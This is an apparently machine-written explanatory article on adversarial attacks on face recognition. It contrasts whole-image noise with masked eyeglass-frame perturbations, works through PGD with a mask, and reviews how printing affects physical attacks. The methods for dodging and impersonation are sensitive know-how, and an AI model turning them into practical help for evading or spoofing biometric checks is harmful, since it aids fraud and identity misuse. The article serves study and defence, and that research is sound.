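# Digital and physically realisable adversarial attacks on face recognition: how the size bound and the spatial mask separate them

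## Face recognition, perturbation size and perturbed area

An adversarial attack on face recognition is a deliberate change to the image of a face that makes a recognition system fail to recognise the person or mistake them for somebody else. Researchers describe these changes with two quantities. The size bound, ε, limits how much any pixel value may change, and the mask, M, marks which pixels may change. Faint noise over the whole photograph, too weak for a viewer to notice, has a small ε and a mask that covers the entire image. A garish pattern confined to a small area, such as the frame of a pair of glasses, has a large ε and a mask that covers only that area.

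Face recognition is now used to unlock phones, approve payments and check travellers at airports. To attack these systems with noise, someone must be able to edit the image file after the camera has produced it. An attacker who wears glasses doesn't need that access.

### From photograph to decision

The face recognition systems discussed here are deep neural networks preceded by some conventional image processing. A camera produces a digital image, and a detector finds the face and draws a box round it. An alignment step then locates landmarks (eyes, nose, mouth, jaw) and shifts, scales and rotates the crop until they sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that FaceNet, a 2015 Google system, achieved 98.87% accuracy with a plain central crop and 99.63% with alignment on a standard test set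 of 13,233 photographs, which means alignment removed about two thirds of the errors.

The network turns the aligned crop into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the face. Training places the vectors for photographs of the same person close together and those for different people far apart. The next step depends on whether everyone the system must recognise is known in advance.

A closed-set system is trained on photographs of every person it will have to name, and its last layer produces one score per person. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the system reports the person with the highest probability. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) built closed-set systems with 100 people, and so 100 outputs, in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing recognition systems under different attacks. Such a system cannot answer "none of these",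 so it will name one of the 100 people even when shown a stranger.

An open-set system can handle people who were not in its training data. It computes feature vectors for a new photograph (the probe) and a stored one (the gallery image), then measures their similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between the vectors (cosine similarity). If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system declares a match. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances, in which different people are matched, but increases false rejections, in which two photographs of the same person are not. Tong and colleagues set the threshold so that the false acceptance rate is 0.001, which means that one in a thousand pairs of different people is accepted as a match. The task is called verification when the probe is compared with one gallery image, and identification when the system searches a whole gallery for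 the closest face.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker who tries to avoid being recognised as themselves is dodging (Kilany and Mahfouz say "obfuscation"), and one who tries to be recognised as a particular other person is attempting impersonation. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) equates dodging with the untargeted attacks of the wider literature on image classifiers, and impersonation with the targeted ones.

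A closed-set system always returns a known identity, so a dodger succeeds when any other person gets the top score, and is then identified as that person. In open-set verification, the dodger only has to push the similarity below the threshold and need not resemble anyone. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Impersonation is normally the harder goal because the attacker has to match one chosen identity. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as, in effect, a shortcut for trying every possible target and keeping the nearest.

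Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, they know its architecture and parameters and can compute its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the model's error, and how steeply the error would rise. In a black-box attack, they lack this information. They can estimate the gradient by sending the target system many images and observing its outputs, or they can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the result also works on the target, which is called transfer. Tong and colleagues used transfer for their black-box tests because the query method requires a great many online probes. A given image may not transfer, so they attacked several substitute models at once, since a change that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead another.

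Black-box attacks also vary in how much the attacker knows. An attacker may know the target's architecture but not its training data, or the reverse, and Tong and colleagues treat these as separate cases.

### Three norms on four pixels

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Papers usually divide these values by 255, so a change of "8/255" means eight steps on the original scale. A perturbation, δ, is a list of the same length that gives the change to each value.

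The table shows three ways to change an image of four grey pixels with values 100, 150, 200 and 50. It gives the size of each change under the three common norms, in steps of the 0 to 255 scale.

| Perturbation δ | ℓ∞ (largest single change) | ℓ2 (Euclidean length) | ℓ0 (values changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+8, −8, +8, −8) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| (0, 0, +16, 0) | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| (0, 0, −200, 0) | 200 | 200 | 1 |

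The ℓ2 figure in the top row is √(8² + 8² + 8² + 8²) = 16. In general, for a positive number p,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

and the ℓ∞ norm is what this approaches as p grows without limit, when the largest entry swamps the rest. The ℓ0 "norm" is simply a count. (On colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than values, so a pixel whose red, green and blue all change adds one to the total, not three.)

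The top two rows have the same ℓ2 norm, although one perturbation changes every pixel and the other changes only one. This effect is large on a real photograph. Tong and colleagues use colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Moving every value by 8/255 adds faint noise to the whole picture and gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. Turning a black square of 7 × 7 pixels white gives about 12.1. The ℓ∞ norm separates the two changes (8/255 against 1), and so does ℓ0.

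None of the three numbers measures what a person would notice, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Adding 8 to every pixel of the four-pixel image gives the same three numbers as the top row of the table, but on a photograph this change would look like a slight brightening, not noise. An ℓ∞ bound is a rough proxy for invisibility that works fairly well when the bound is very small but gives little information when it is large.

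### One problem, two settings

With these pieces the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem. For dodging in a closed-set system, in the form Tong and colleagues use for both kinds of attack and with the pixel range written out, it is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(S(x + M\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad 0 \le x + M\delta \le 1$$

Here x is the original photograph, y the person in it, S the recognition system and L the loss, which grows as S assigns less probability to y. The mask M is an array of ones and zeros the same size as the image. It multiplies δ entry by entry, so a zero in M cancels the corresponding change in δ. The last condition keeps every pixel value between black and white.

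A white-box attacker solves this in small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, uses it to change the pixel values where M is one so that the loss increases, and then clips any change that exceeds ε or takes a pixel outside its valid range.

The attacker's goal and the type of system change only the quantity that the attack maximises or minimises. In the open-set rows below, S returns a feature vector and d is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity).

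| System | Goal | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | Dodging | maximise L(S(x + Mδ), y), with y the true identity |
| Closed-set | Impersonation | minimise L(S(x + Mδ), y′), with y′ the target identity |
| Open-set | Dodging | maximise d(S(x + Mδ), S(x*)), with x* a gallery photograph of the same person |
| Open-set | Impersonation | minimise d(S(x + Mδ), S(x′)), with x′ a gallery photograph of the target |

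The attack's objective is separate from the test of its success. An impersonator may halve the distance to the target's photograph and still fail because the similarity has not crossed the threshold.

Digital and physically realisable attacks correspond to different choices of the size bound ε and the spatial mask M in this problem. Tong and colleagues used these values under the ℓ∞ norm, and the four-pixel image illustrates them.

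| | Digital attack | Physically realisable attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size bound ε | 8/255 | 255/255 |
| Mask M | ones everywhere | ones inside a small region, such as an eyeglass frame, and zeros elsewhere |
| Images within reach of (100, 150, 200, 50) | 92–108, 142–158, 192–208, 42–58 | 100, 150, anything from 0 to 255, 50 (if M covers the third pixel) |
| What limits the attacker | the size bound, and the pixel range near black and white | the mask and the pixel range |
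| Steps per attack | 40 | 200 |

In the digital column, the mask M is all ones, so it excludes no part of the image. Multiplying δ by M leaves δ unchanged, and M could be dropped from the formula.

In the other column, the size bound excludes nothing. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a pixel at 100 can fall by at most 100 or rise by at most 155, and no pixel can change by more than 255. The pixel range therefore already enforces ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 255/255, and the bound is included only to keep the notation uniform. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write their masked problem with no norm bound, which is equivalent.

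Replacing pixels is also equivalent to adding to them when ε is 255/255. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the attacked image as (1 − M)x + Mp, where p is the pattern on the glasses or sticker. Setting δ = p − x inside the mask then produces any pattern p. The replacement form is closer to how a physical object behaves. A printed frame has fixed colours, so p stays the same from one photograph to the next while δ changes.

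The standard digital setting combines a small size bound with a mask that covers the whole image, while the standard physically realisable setting combines a large bound with a small mask, such as an eyeglass frame. If both limits were loose, with ε = 255/255 and a mask of all ones, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could submit any image, including a genuine photograph of the target. If both were tight, with changes of at most 8/255 inside an eyeglass frame, both standard settings would already allow every permitted change, so the attacker could never do better than in either of them. Neither standard setting contains the other, because the eyeglass mask excludes noise on the forehead and the small bound excludes a change of 200/255 on the frame. A proof of robustness to one therefore would not carry over to the other.

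The masked setting resembles a bound on the ℓ0 norm, as Wu and colleagues note, because both limit how many pixels change but not by how much. However, an attacker with an ℓ0 budget chooses the pixels, and could scatter a few thousand changes over the face wherever the gradient is steepest, in a pattern nobody could wear. A mask fixes the pixels in advance, normally in one or a few connected pieces. These pieces need not be tiny, since the eyeglass frames used by Wu and colleagues cover 6.5% of the image, and the stickers Tong and colleagues used on the cheeks and forehead cover about 20%.

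### Simulated, printed and photographed

Everything so far, including both columns of the table, describes arithmetic on image files, with no printer or camera involved. The terms are easy to confuse here, so three things need separate names.

From here on, a "digital attack" means adding a small perturbation across the whole image and submitting the altered file to the system. A physically realisable attack also alters a file, but it confines a large perturbation to a region where a real object could carry it. A physical attack uses the real object. *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), which introduced adversarial eyeglasses, tested such attacks by having people wear the printed frames in front of a camera.

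The literature does not separate physical attacks from digital simulations of them very well. Wu and colleagues call their attacks "physically realizable" because they simulate stickers and glasses on digital images, leaving aside printing and viewpoint, but they say they will use that term and "physical attacks" interchangeably for simplicity. Tong and colleagues first describe physically realisable attacks as ones that a camera captures, and a page later as the digital representation of physical attacks. A success rate reported for "physical" attacks in this field may therefore come from digitally edited images, so it is worth checking whether the attack was actually photographed.

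Simulating physical attacks is reasonable because an attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and making and photographing a new pair of glasses at each step would be impractical. Wu and colleagues add that their purpose is defence. If the simulated attacker is stronger than any real one, a system that withstands the simulation should also withstand real attacks.

In this sense, both groups call robustness to the simulation a lower bound on robustness to the physical attack. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the simulated attack's "fewer constraints and larger solution space". The simulated attacker can set each pixel in the frame to any exact colour and compute a new pattern for every photograph. The wearer has only one pattern, limited to colours the printer can produce, and it must keep working as the head turns. If the simulation can generate every image a camera could record of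 the wearer, the worst simulated image is at least as damaging as the worst real one.

That condition relies heavily on the simulation being faithful. Real glasses slip, cast shadows and catch reflections, which changes pixels outside the mask. They are also on the face before detection and alignment, whereas Tong and colleagues align their photographs first and attack the aligned image. A frame that threw the alignment off would shift the entire face within the crop, which no δ confined to an eyeglass mask can do. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker loses information between file and object and back to file because of the printer's resolution, the material, the camera, the light, the angle and the distance. These factors usually do hinder the attacker, but poor light and a turned head also make any face harder to recognise, with or without an attack, which helps someone trying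 to avoid recognition. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, still criticise purely digital test set-ups for failing to represent how real cameras behave.

Even if the simulation were perfectly faithful, the accuracy measured under a simulated attack might not be a lower bound on accuracy under the physical one. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only show that a model is no more robust than a certain level, because a better attack may exist; showing that the model is at least that robust takes a proof. Suppose a system still recognises 70 people out of 100 under a simulated eyeglass attack, but the best possible simulated attack would have left only 40. The lower-bound argument then implies only that printed glasses will leave at least 40, so they might leave 50, well under the measured 70. The measured figure is a useful lower bound only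 when the simulated attack comes close to the strongest one the mask permits, which is a good reason to run such tests with full knowledge of the model and many steps.

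## Small changes spread over the whole image, 2013 to 2017

The first work on adversarial examples in deep networks had no size bound. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) = l, \quad 0 \le x + \delta \le 1$$

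Here f is the classifier and l the wrong label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they replaced the requirement on the label with a penalty. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise c‖δ‖ plus the network's loss for the label l, and searched over the weight c for a small δ that changed the label. This method is approximate, so a smaller δ may exist.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported small changes that made AlexNet, an object recogniser from 2012, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If this is the root-mean-square change that the paper uses elsewhere, a typical pixel value changed by less than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

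A comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size in causing errors. On small images of handwritten digits, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 were enough to make one network misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Even noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits left accuracy at 51%.

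The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data and attacked the first. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of the resulting images, but 43% after the researchers scaled the distortion up to 0.1. Gaussian noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7%. A quirk of one training run could not produce this result. The researchers suggested that adversarial images lie in tiny pockets that are improbable but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals, though they said they did not deeply understand how common these pockets are.

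None of these networks recognised faces, but the method works with any differentiable loss. *Accessorize to a Crime* restates the objective for face recognition, with a constant that balances misclassification against visibility. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, also begin their account of attack methods with L-BFGS.

### Many small pushes in the same direction

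A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the pockets were unnecessary. Ordinary image files round each value to one of 256 levels, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than the rounding. A linear classifier can't. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, and a perturbation adds w·δ to that sum. If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and an average weight of magnitude m, the sum then grows by

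$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 pixel values. If m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, each value contributes about 0.00004, and together they contribute 5.9. The effect of the perturbation grows with the number of inputs, while its ℓ∞ norm stays the same.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly near any given image, partly because designers choose components that are easy to train. This suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the loss as linear and takes a single step:

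$$\delta = \epsilon\; \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen outcome. With FGSM, ε becomes a limit set in advance on the size of the change, and the attack maximises the loss within that limit.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) attacked classifiers using a single gradient computation per image. When each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range (ε = 0.25), a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% misclassified 99% of the attacked digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The justification for this large bound was that the digits are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read them. For a photograph and GoogLeNet, an object recogniser, the paper used ε = 0.007, so what counted as "small" already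 depended on the images.

The linear account also explains why random noise has so little effect. Each random change is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so the effects mostly cancel. If all 150,528 gradient entries had equal magnitude, random signs would typically have a net effect about 388 times smaller (the square root of 150,528) than signs chosen to match the gradient. The account also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

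Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected parts of this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, so they argued that vulnerability should grow with the square root of the number of inputs. Doubling an image's width and height would then double vulnerability, not quadruple it. Their experiments with enlarged photographs supported this. The correction applies to comparisons between networks built for different image sizes. Within one trained network the weights are fixed, so each extra pixel the attacker controls still adds to the attack's effect.

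*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more direct objection to the linear hypothesis. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and apply a different linear function in each. The paper takes the hypothesis to imply that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region. In practice they lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than random directions did. This counts against the strict version of the hypothesis. But the slope need not change much at a boundary, so the network's output can still be roughly linear along a path through many regions.

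There is still no agreed explanation for adversarial examples, although an attacker can compute a gradient without knowing why it is large. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one partly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explores the same idea using PGD attacks. Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds on this account. It suggests that training on attacked images makes a network drop its fragile features, leaving fewer to represent, but it still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open area of research.

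### Projected gradient descent, with the mask

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the fixed bound into a definition of robustness. They first specify the set of perturbations an attacker may use, and then train the network's parameters θ against the worst member of that set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

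The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training. The allowed perturbations are those in the ℓ∞ ball, which change no value by more than ε. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) uses this ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and calls for better measures. Later experiments with viewers examined whether small norms correspond to what people see.

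Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the inner problem approximately. It repeats the FGSM step with a shorter step length, α, and brings the result back inside the ball each time. Mądry and colleagues, who credit the multi-step version to earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, wrote it for the whole image. Adding a mask M changes one line:

1. Start with a random δ, each value between −ε and ε.
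2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values at the current image, x + Mδ.
3. Where M is one, add α to δ if g is positive and subtract α if g is negative. Where M is zero, do nothing.
4. Clip every value of δ to lie between −ε and ε.
5. Clip again so that x + Mδ stays between 0 and 1.
6. Go back to step 2 until the allotted number of steps runs out.

As a formula, with Π standing for both clips,

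$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\, M\, \mathrm{sign}(g^{t})\big)$$

For example, a pixel has a value of 100, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, and starts from no change for simplicity. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108. If the gradient changes sign, the value falls again. An impersonator minimises the loss instead, and so reverses the signs in step 3.

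At the same step length, turning a black pixel white would take 128 steps, so an attack with a large ε needs more steps or longer ones. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran PGD over many values of ε in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* and found that some standard step lengths are too short for δ ever to reach the bound. The attack's effective bound is then smaller than the one its users report.

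Repeating the step makes the attack considerably stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of objects, against PGD with ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

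"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also tested whether projected gradient descent (PGD) gets stuck in poor solutions, a reasonable concern for a function with many separate peaks. For each of a handful of images, PGD was restarted from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at distinct perturbations with very similar losses, so the paper conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Restarts cannot rule out an isolated higher peak, but the conjecture gave the field a good reason to adopt PGD as its standard test. Small-bound attacks on face recognition followed from 2019.

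### Trading size for area

The same gradient shows how much an attacker loses by accepting a mask. For small changes, the loss after the attack is approximately

$$L(x + M\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i M_i\, g_i\, \delta_i$$

Where M is zero, a term contributes nothing. Where M is one, the best choice is δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if it is negative, which contributes ε|gᵢ|. No other δ within the bound can do better, so the largest first-order gain is

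$$\epsilon \sum_i M_i\, |g_i| = \epsilon\, \|Mg\|_1$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, without a mask, a bound ε on the ℓp norm yields a gain of ε times the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ∞ bound therefore yields ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and an ℓ2 bound yields ε times its ℓ2 norm.

The attacker can raise this gain by increasing ε or enlarging the mask. If every gradient entry had the same magnitude, the gain would depend only on the total amount of change, and many tiny changes could produce as much gain as a few large ones.

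A rough calculation, not an experimental finding, suggests that the two standard settings allow similar total changes to the image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the digital attack moves all 150,528 values by 8/255, a total of about 4,722. An eyeglass frame that covers 6.5% of the image contains about 9,784 values. With ε = 255/255, the attacker can push each one to 0 or 1, depending on the gradient. A value at x can rise by 1 − x or fall by x, so if both directions are equally likely, it moves by 0.5 on average, whatever x is. The total for the frame is then about 4,892, or 4% more than for the whole image.

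| | Whole image at 8/255 | Frame over 6.5% of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 150,528 | about 9,784 |
| Average change to each | 8/255 (about 0.03) | 0.5 |
| Total change (ℓ1 norm) | about 4,722 | about 4,892 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) | about 12 | about 49, if the skin and background under it are mid-grey |

The whole-image figures are maximums, because a pixel close to black or white may not be able to change by the full 8/255 in the direction the attack requires.

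If a is the share of the image under the mask, the totals break even when a/2 = ε, or a = 2ε, which is about 6.3% at 8/255. A square patch with sides a quarter as long as the image's would cover almost exactly that share. Halving the digital bound to 4/255 halves the break-even area to 3.1%. Stickers that cover 20% of the image, like the ones on the cheeks and forehead described earlier, would give a total of about 15,000, more than three times the maximum for noise at 8/255.

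In these terms, a garish pair of glasses and invisible noise have about the same strength, but their ℓ2 norms differ greatly. If every value under the frame starts at mid-grey and moves by half the range, the change has about four times the ℓ2 norm of the noise. Starting from a mixture of darker and lighter values would make the norm larger still on average, because squaring gives extra weight to larger moves. An ℓ2 ball with a radius of 12, sized to admit the noise, therefore excludes the frame. Within that ball, an attacker could change every value under the frame by only about 31 steps out of 255, or move fewer than 200 of its roughly 3,260 pixels by half the range.

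A search for the smallest ℓ2 change would not normally produce a change confined to a glasses-shaped region. If the gradient is equally large at every pixel, a change confined to such a region, covering 6.5% of the image, needs an ℓ2 norm about four times as large to achieve the same gain in the attack's objective.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the trade-off between the size of a change and its area directly, but on objects rather than faces. They used PGD to attack a standard ImageNet classifier on 10,000 photographs, each with 150,528 values, as in the calculation. The attack could change only a randomly chosen share of those values. Under the ℓ∞ norm, success depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by that share. Under the ℓ2 norm, it depended on ε multiplied by the square root of the share. The linear formula predicts both results. Success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled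 less than about a tenth of the values.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Godfrey and colleagues scattered the changeable values at random, so each mask sampled the gradient more or less evenly. An eyeglass frame sits around the eyes. If the average gradient there is three times the average over the whole image, the break-even area drops from 6.3% to about 2.1%. If the frame lies where the network is insensitive, the break-even area rises. The formula accounts for this difference because it adds up the actual gradient entries under the mask, but assuming equal entries leaves it out. Godfrey and colleagues expect well-chosen sets of pixels to do better than their random ones.

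The first-order formula is also less reliable for large steps, because a gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and half a pixel's range is a large move. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the formula's error grows with the square of ε. A pixel that moves by half its range moves about 16 times as far as one that moves by 8/255. Its first-order contribution is therefore about 16 times as large, but the error from the loss's curvature along that pixel is about 250 times as large. That error may help or hinder the attacker.

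The experimental evidence for the linear formula comes mostly from changes much smaller than those in an eyeglass-frame attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient size predicted vulnerability very closely, but they tested this with ε at 0.5% of the pixel range, little more than one step out of 255. Mądry and colleagues found that the formula held less well as the bound grew. The perturbations that PGD found became less aligned with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it. A real attack on an eyeglass frame may therefore gain much more or much less than 4,892, though PGD handles the changing gradient better than a single-step attack because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

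## Printing loss and the printed eyeglass frames of 2016

The gradient methods described so far assume that the network receives exactly the pixel values the attacker computed. An attacker standing in front of a camera can't ensure this, because a printer turns the values into ink and the camera turns the ink back into values. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter measured how much printing distorts these values, then designed an attack to withstand the distortion. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of methods for hiding faces from recognition systems, credits their eyeglass frames with setting the pattern for later physical attacks on face recognition.

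### Changes too small to print

The four researchers began with image files. Their first target was a published network that recognises 2,622 celebrities, and they knew its architecture and parameters. For each goal they picked 20 of those people at random, took three photographs of each, and let the attack change any pixel on the face. Every dodging attempt succeeded, and so did every impersonation. The average change to a pixel on the face was 1.7 on the scale of 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 0.93. (Later in the paper, the same measure adds up the changes to a pixel's red, green and blue values. If it does so here too, a single value moved by only about 0.6 on average.)

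They also printed a perturbation and scanned it back in. The average error per pixel was 22.9, more than 13 times the change the attack had needed. The standard deviation was 38.22, larger than the mean, which suggests that the errors were very uneven, with many pixels fairly close to the intended colour and some far from it.

The researchers concluded that whole-face attacks were far from practical. The perturbation is faint and has no structure, so nobody could apply it to skin accurately. They argued that even an attacker who managed this would probably fail, because the printing error is usually much larger than the perturbation.

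The first reason is hard to dispute. The second is an inference from two averages, since the team didn't print and test a whole-face perturbation. A large error doesn't necessarily cancel a small perturbation. If the error is unrelated to the gradient, its effects on the loss mostly cancel each other, like those of random noise, and the perturbation survives. Printing defeats the attack when it removes the perturbation itself, for instance by blurring each pixel into its neighbours, and only a test on real paper can show whether it does.

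### Small changes on paper

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran such a test on photographs of objects. They attacked Inception v3, an object-recognition network, and let every pixel value in the image change by at most ε = 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. They knew the network's internals and compared three methods:

- FGSM, the single-step attack.
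- The basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step one unit at a time and clips the result to within ε, much like PGD without the random start.
- The least-likely class method, which takes the same small steps towards the label that the network considers least probable for the image. This is a targeted attack, comparable to impersonation.

They printed clean and attacked images on an ordinary office printer, photographed the sheets with a hand-held phone, and used QR codes in the corners to straighten the photographs and crop out the images. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive this process. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that fail after printing and photographing. An attack counts as successful if the network recognised the image before the attack and misread it afterwards, and it fails if the network recognises the photographed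 image again. The table gives the share of attacks that survived, which is one minus the destruction rate, for randomly chosen images.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.9% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.3% | 47.6% | 47.9% | 59.6% |
| Least-likely class | 17.9% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 27.8% |

Each experiment used 102 images, and only some count towards each figure. Small gaps therefore mean little, but the overall result is clear enough. With FGSM at ε = 16, the network recognised 36.4% of the attacked images from their photographs, compared with 79.8% of the clean ones. Some of the printed images also misled a phone app that ran a different model.

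The iterative attacks were the most effective on digital files but the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. The least-likely class method at ε = 16 cut the network's accuracy to 1% on the files, but accuracy recovered to 60% on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values and so break more easily. Selecting images that had fooled the network with high confidence didn't help these methods. For the basic iterative method at ε = 16, the share of attacks that survived printing and photographing fell from 59.6% to 40%.

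To find out which changes undo the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues also applied simple transformations to the files of adversarial images made with ε = 16. Changes in brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, in some cases 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks. The kind of error therefore matters as well as its size, so the average error of 22.9 is not enough to predict whether a faint perturbation will survive.

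Even so, these results give some support to the pessimism about whole-face attacks. Sharif's team used up to 300 small steps of gradient descent to find their changes of 1.7. The closest entries in the table are the two iterative methods at ε = 2, where 28.3% and 17.9% of attacks survived. The comparison is rough because the networks, tasks and printers all differed.

The printing experiment also favours the attacker, because a printed picture is much easier to control than a live face. Kurakin and colleagues printed the photograph and the perturbation together on one flat sheet, so the two could not move relative to each other. They pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, and the QR codes let software return every pixel to its original position. A living person turns, blinks and smiles, and the light on the skin changes, so the underlying image x is never quite the one for which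 the attacker computed δ. The attacker would also have to put the perturbation on skin. Kurakin and colleagues mention very subtle markings on a face as a possibility but did not try any. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the printed images seem to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera with little variation in light, distance and angle.

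An attacker willing to hold a picture up to the camera doesn't need a perturbed print of their own face, because they could use an unaltered photograph of the target instead. Bystanders would notice either picture, and many systems check that a live person is present.

Later work has shown that printing error hinders attacks printed on paper less than the 2016 averages imply. At each step of their attack, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed the current image, photographed it and ran the network on the photograph. They then computed the gradient as if printing had changed nothing, and used it to update the image file. This works because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so the gradient's sign stays roughly right even when its size is wrong.

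The test used six images, five of which the network recognised without an attack. After ordinary PGD with ε = 4/255, the network recognised none of the six as files but three as photographs of printouts. After the version with the printer in the loop, it recognised none of the photographs. The test was very small, and the method needs a fresh print for every step, 113 printouts in all. It also needs a surface that the attacker can reprint, which rules out a face.

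### Designing a pattern that survives printing

Sharif's team confined the perturbation to a spatial mask and dropped the bound on its size. Kurakin and colleagues also point out this difference when they compare the two papers.

The mask has the shape of thick-rimmed "geek" frames and covers about 6.5% of the aligned 224 × 224 image, roughly as much as the real frames the team tried. They printed the front of the frames on glossy photo paper with an inkjet printer for about 22 cents, then cut it out and stuck it to a real pair of glasses. The attack therefore requires no marks on the skin, and a wearer can plausibly claim that the glasses are ordinary. Inside the mask, a mid-grey pixel value can change by about 127 steps, more than five times the average printing error.

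The frame attack needs large changes to the pixel values inside the frames. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a revised version of *Adversarial Generative Nets*, reports a digital re-run of the attack that limited each change to 0.12 of the pixel range. Dodging success fell from 100% to between 37% and 85%, depending on the network, and impersonation success fell to 13% or less, although this run also used fewer steps. With a limit of 0.47, dodging success stayed at 100%.

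A wearable pattern must still work when the glasses slip on the nose, and large changes alone do not ensure this. At every step of the optimisation, the team moved the frames by up to three pixels horizontally or vertically and rotated them by up to four degrees, so a pattern that works only in one exact position scores badly.

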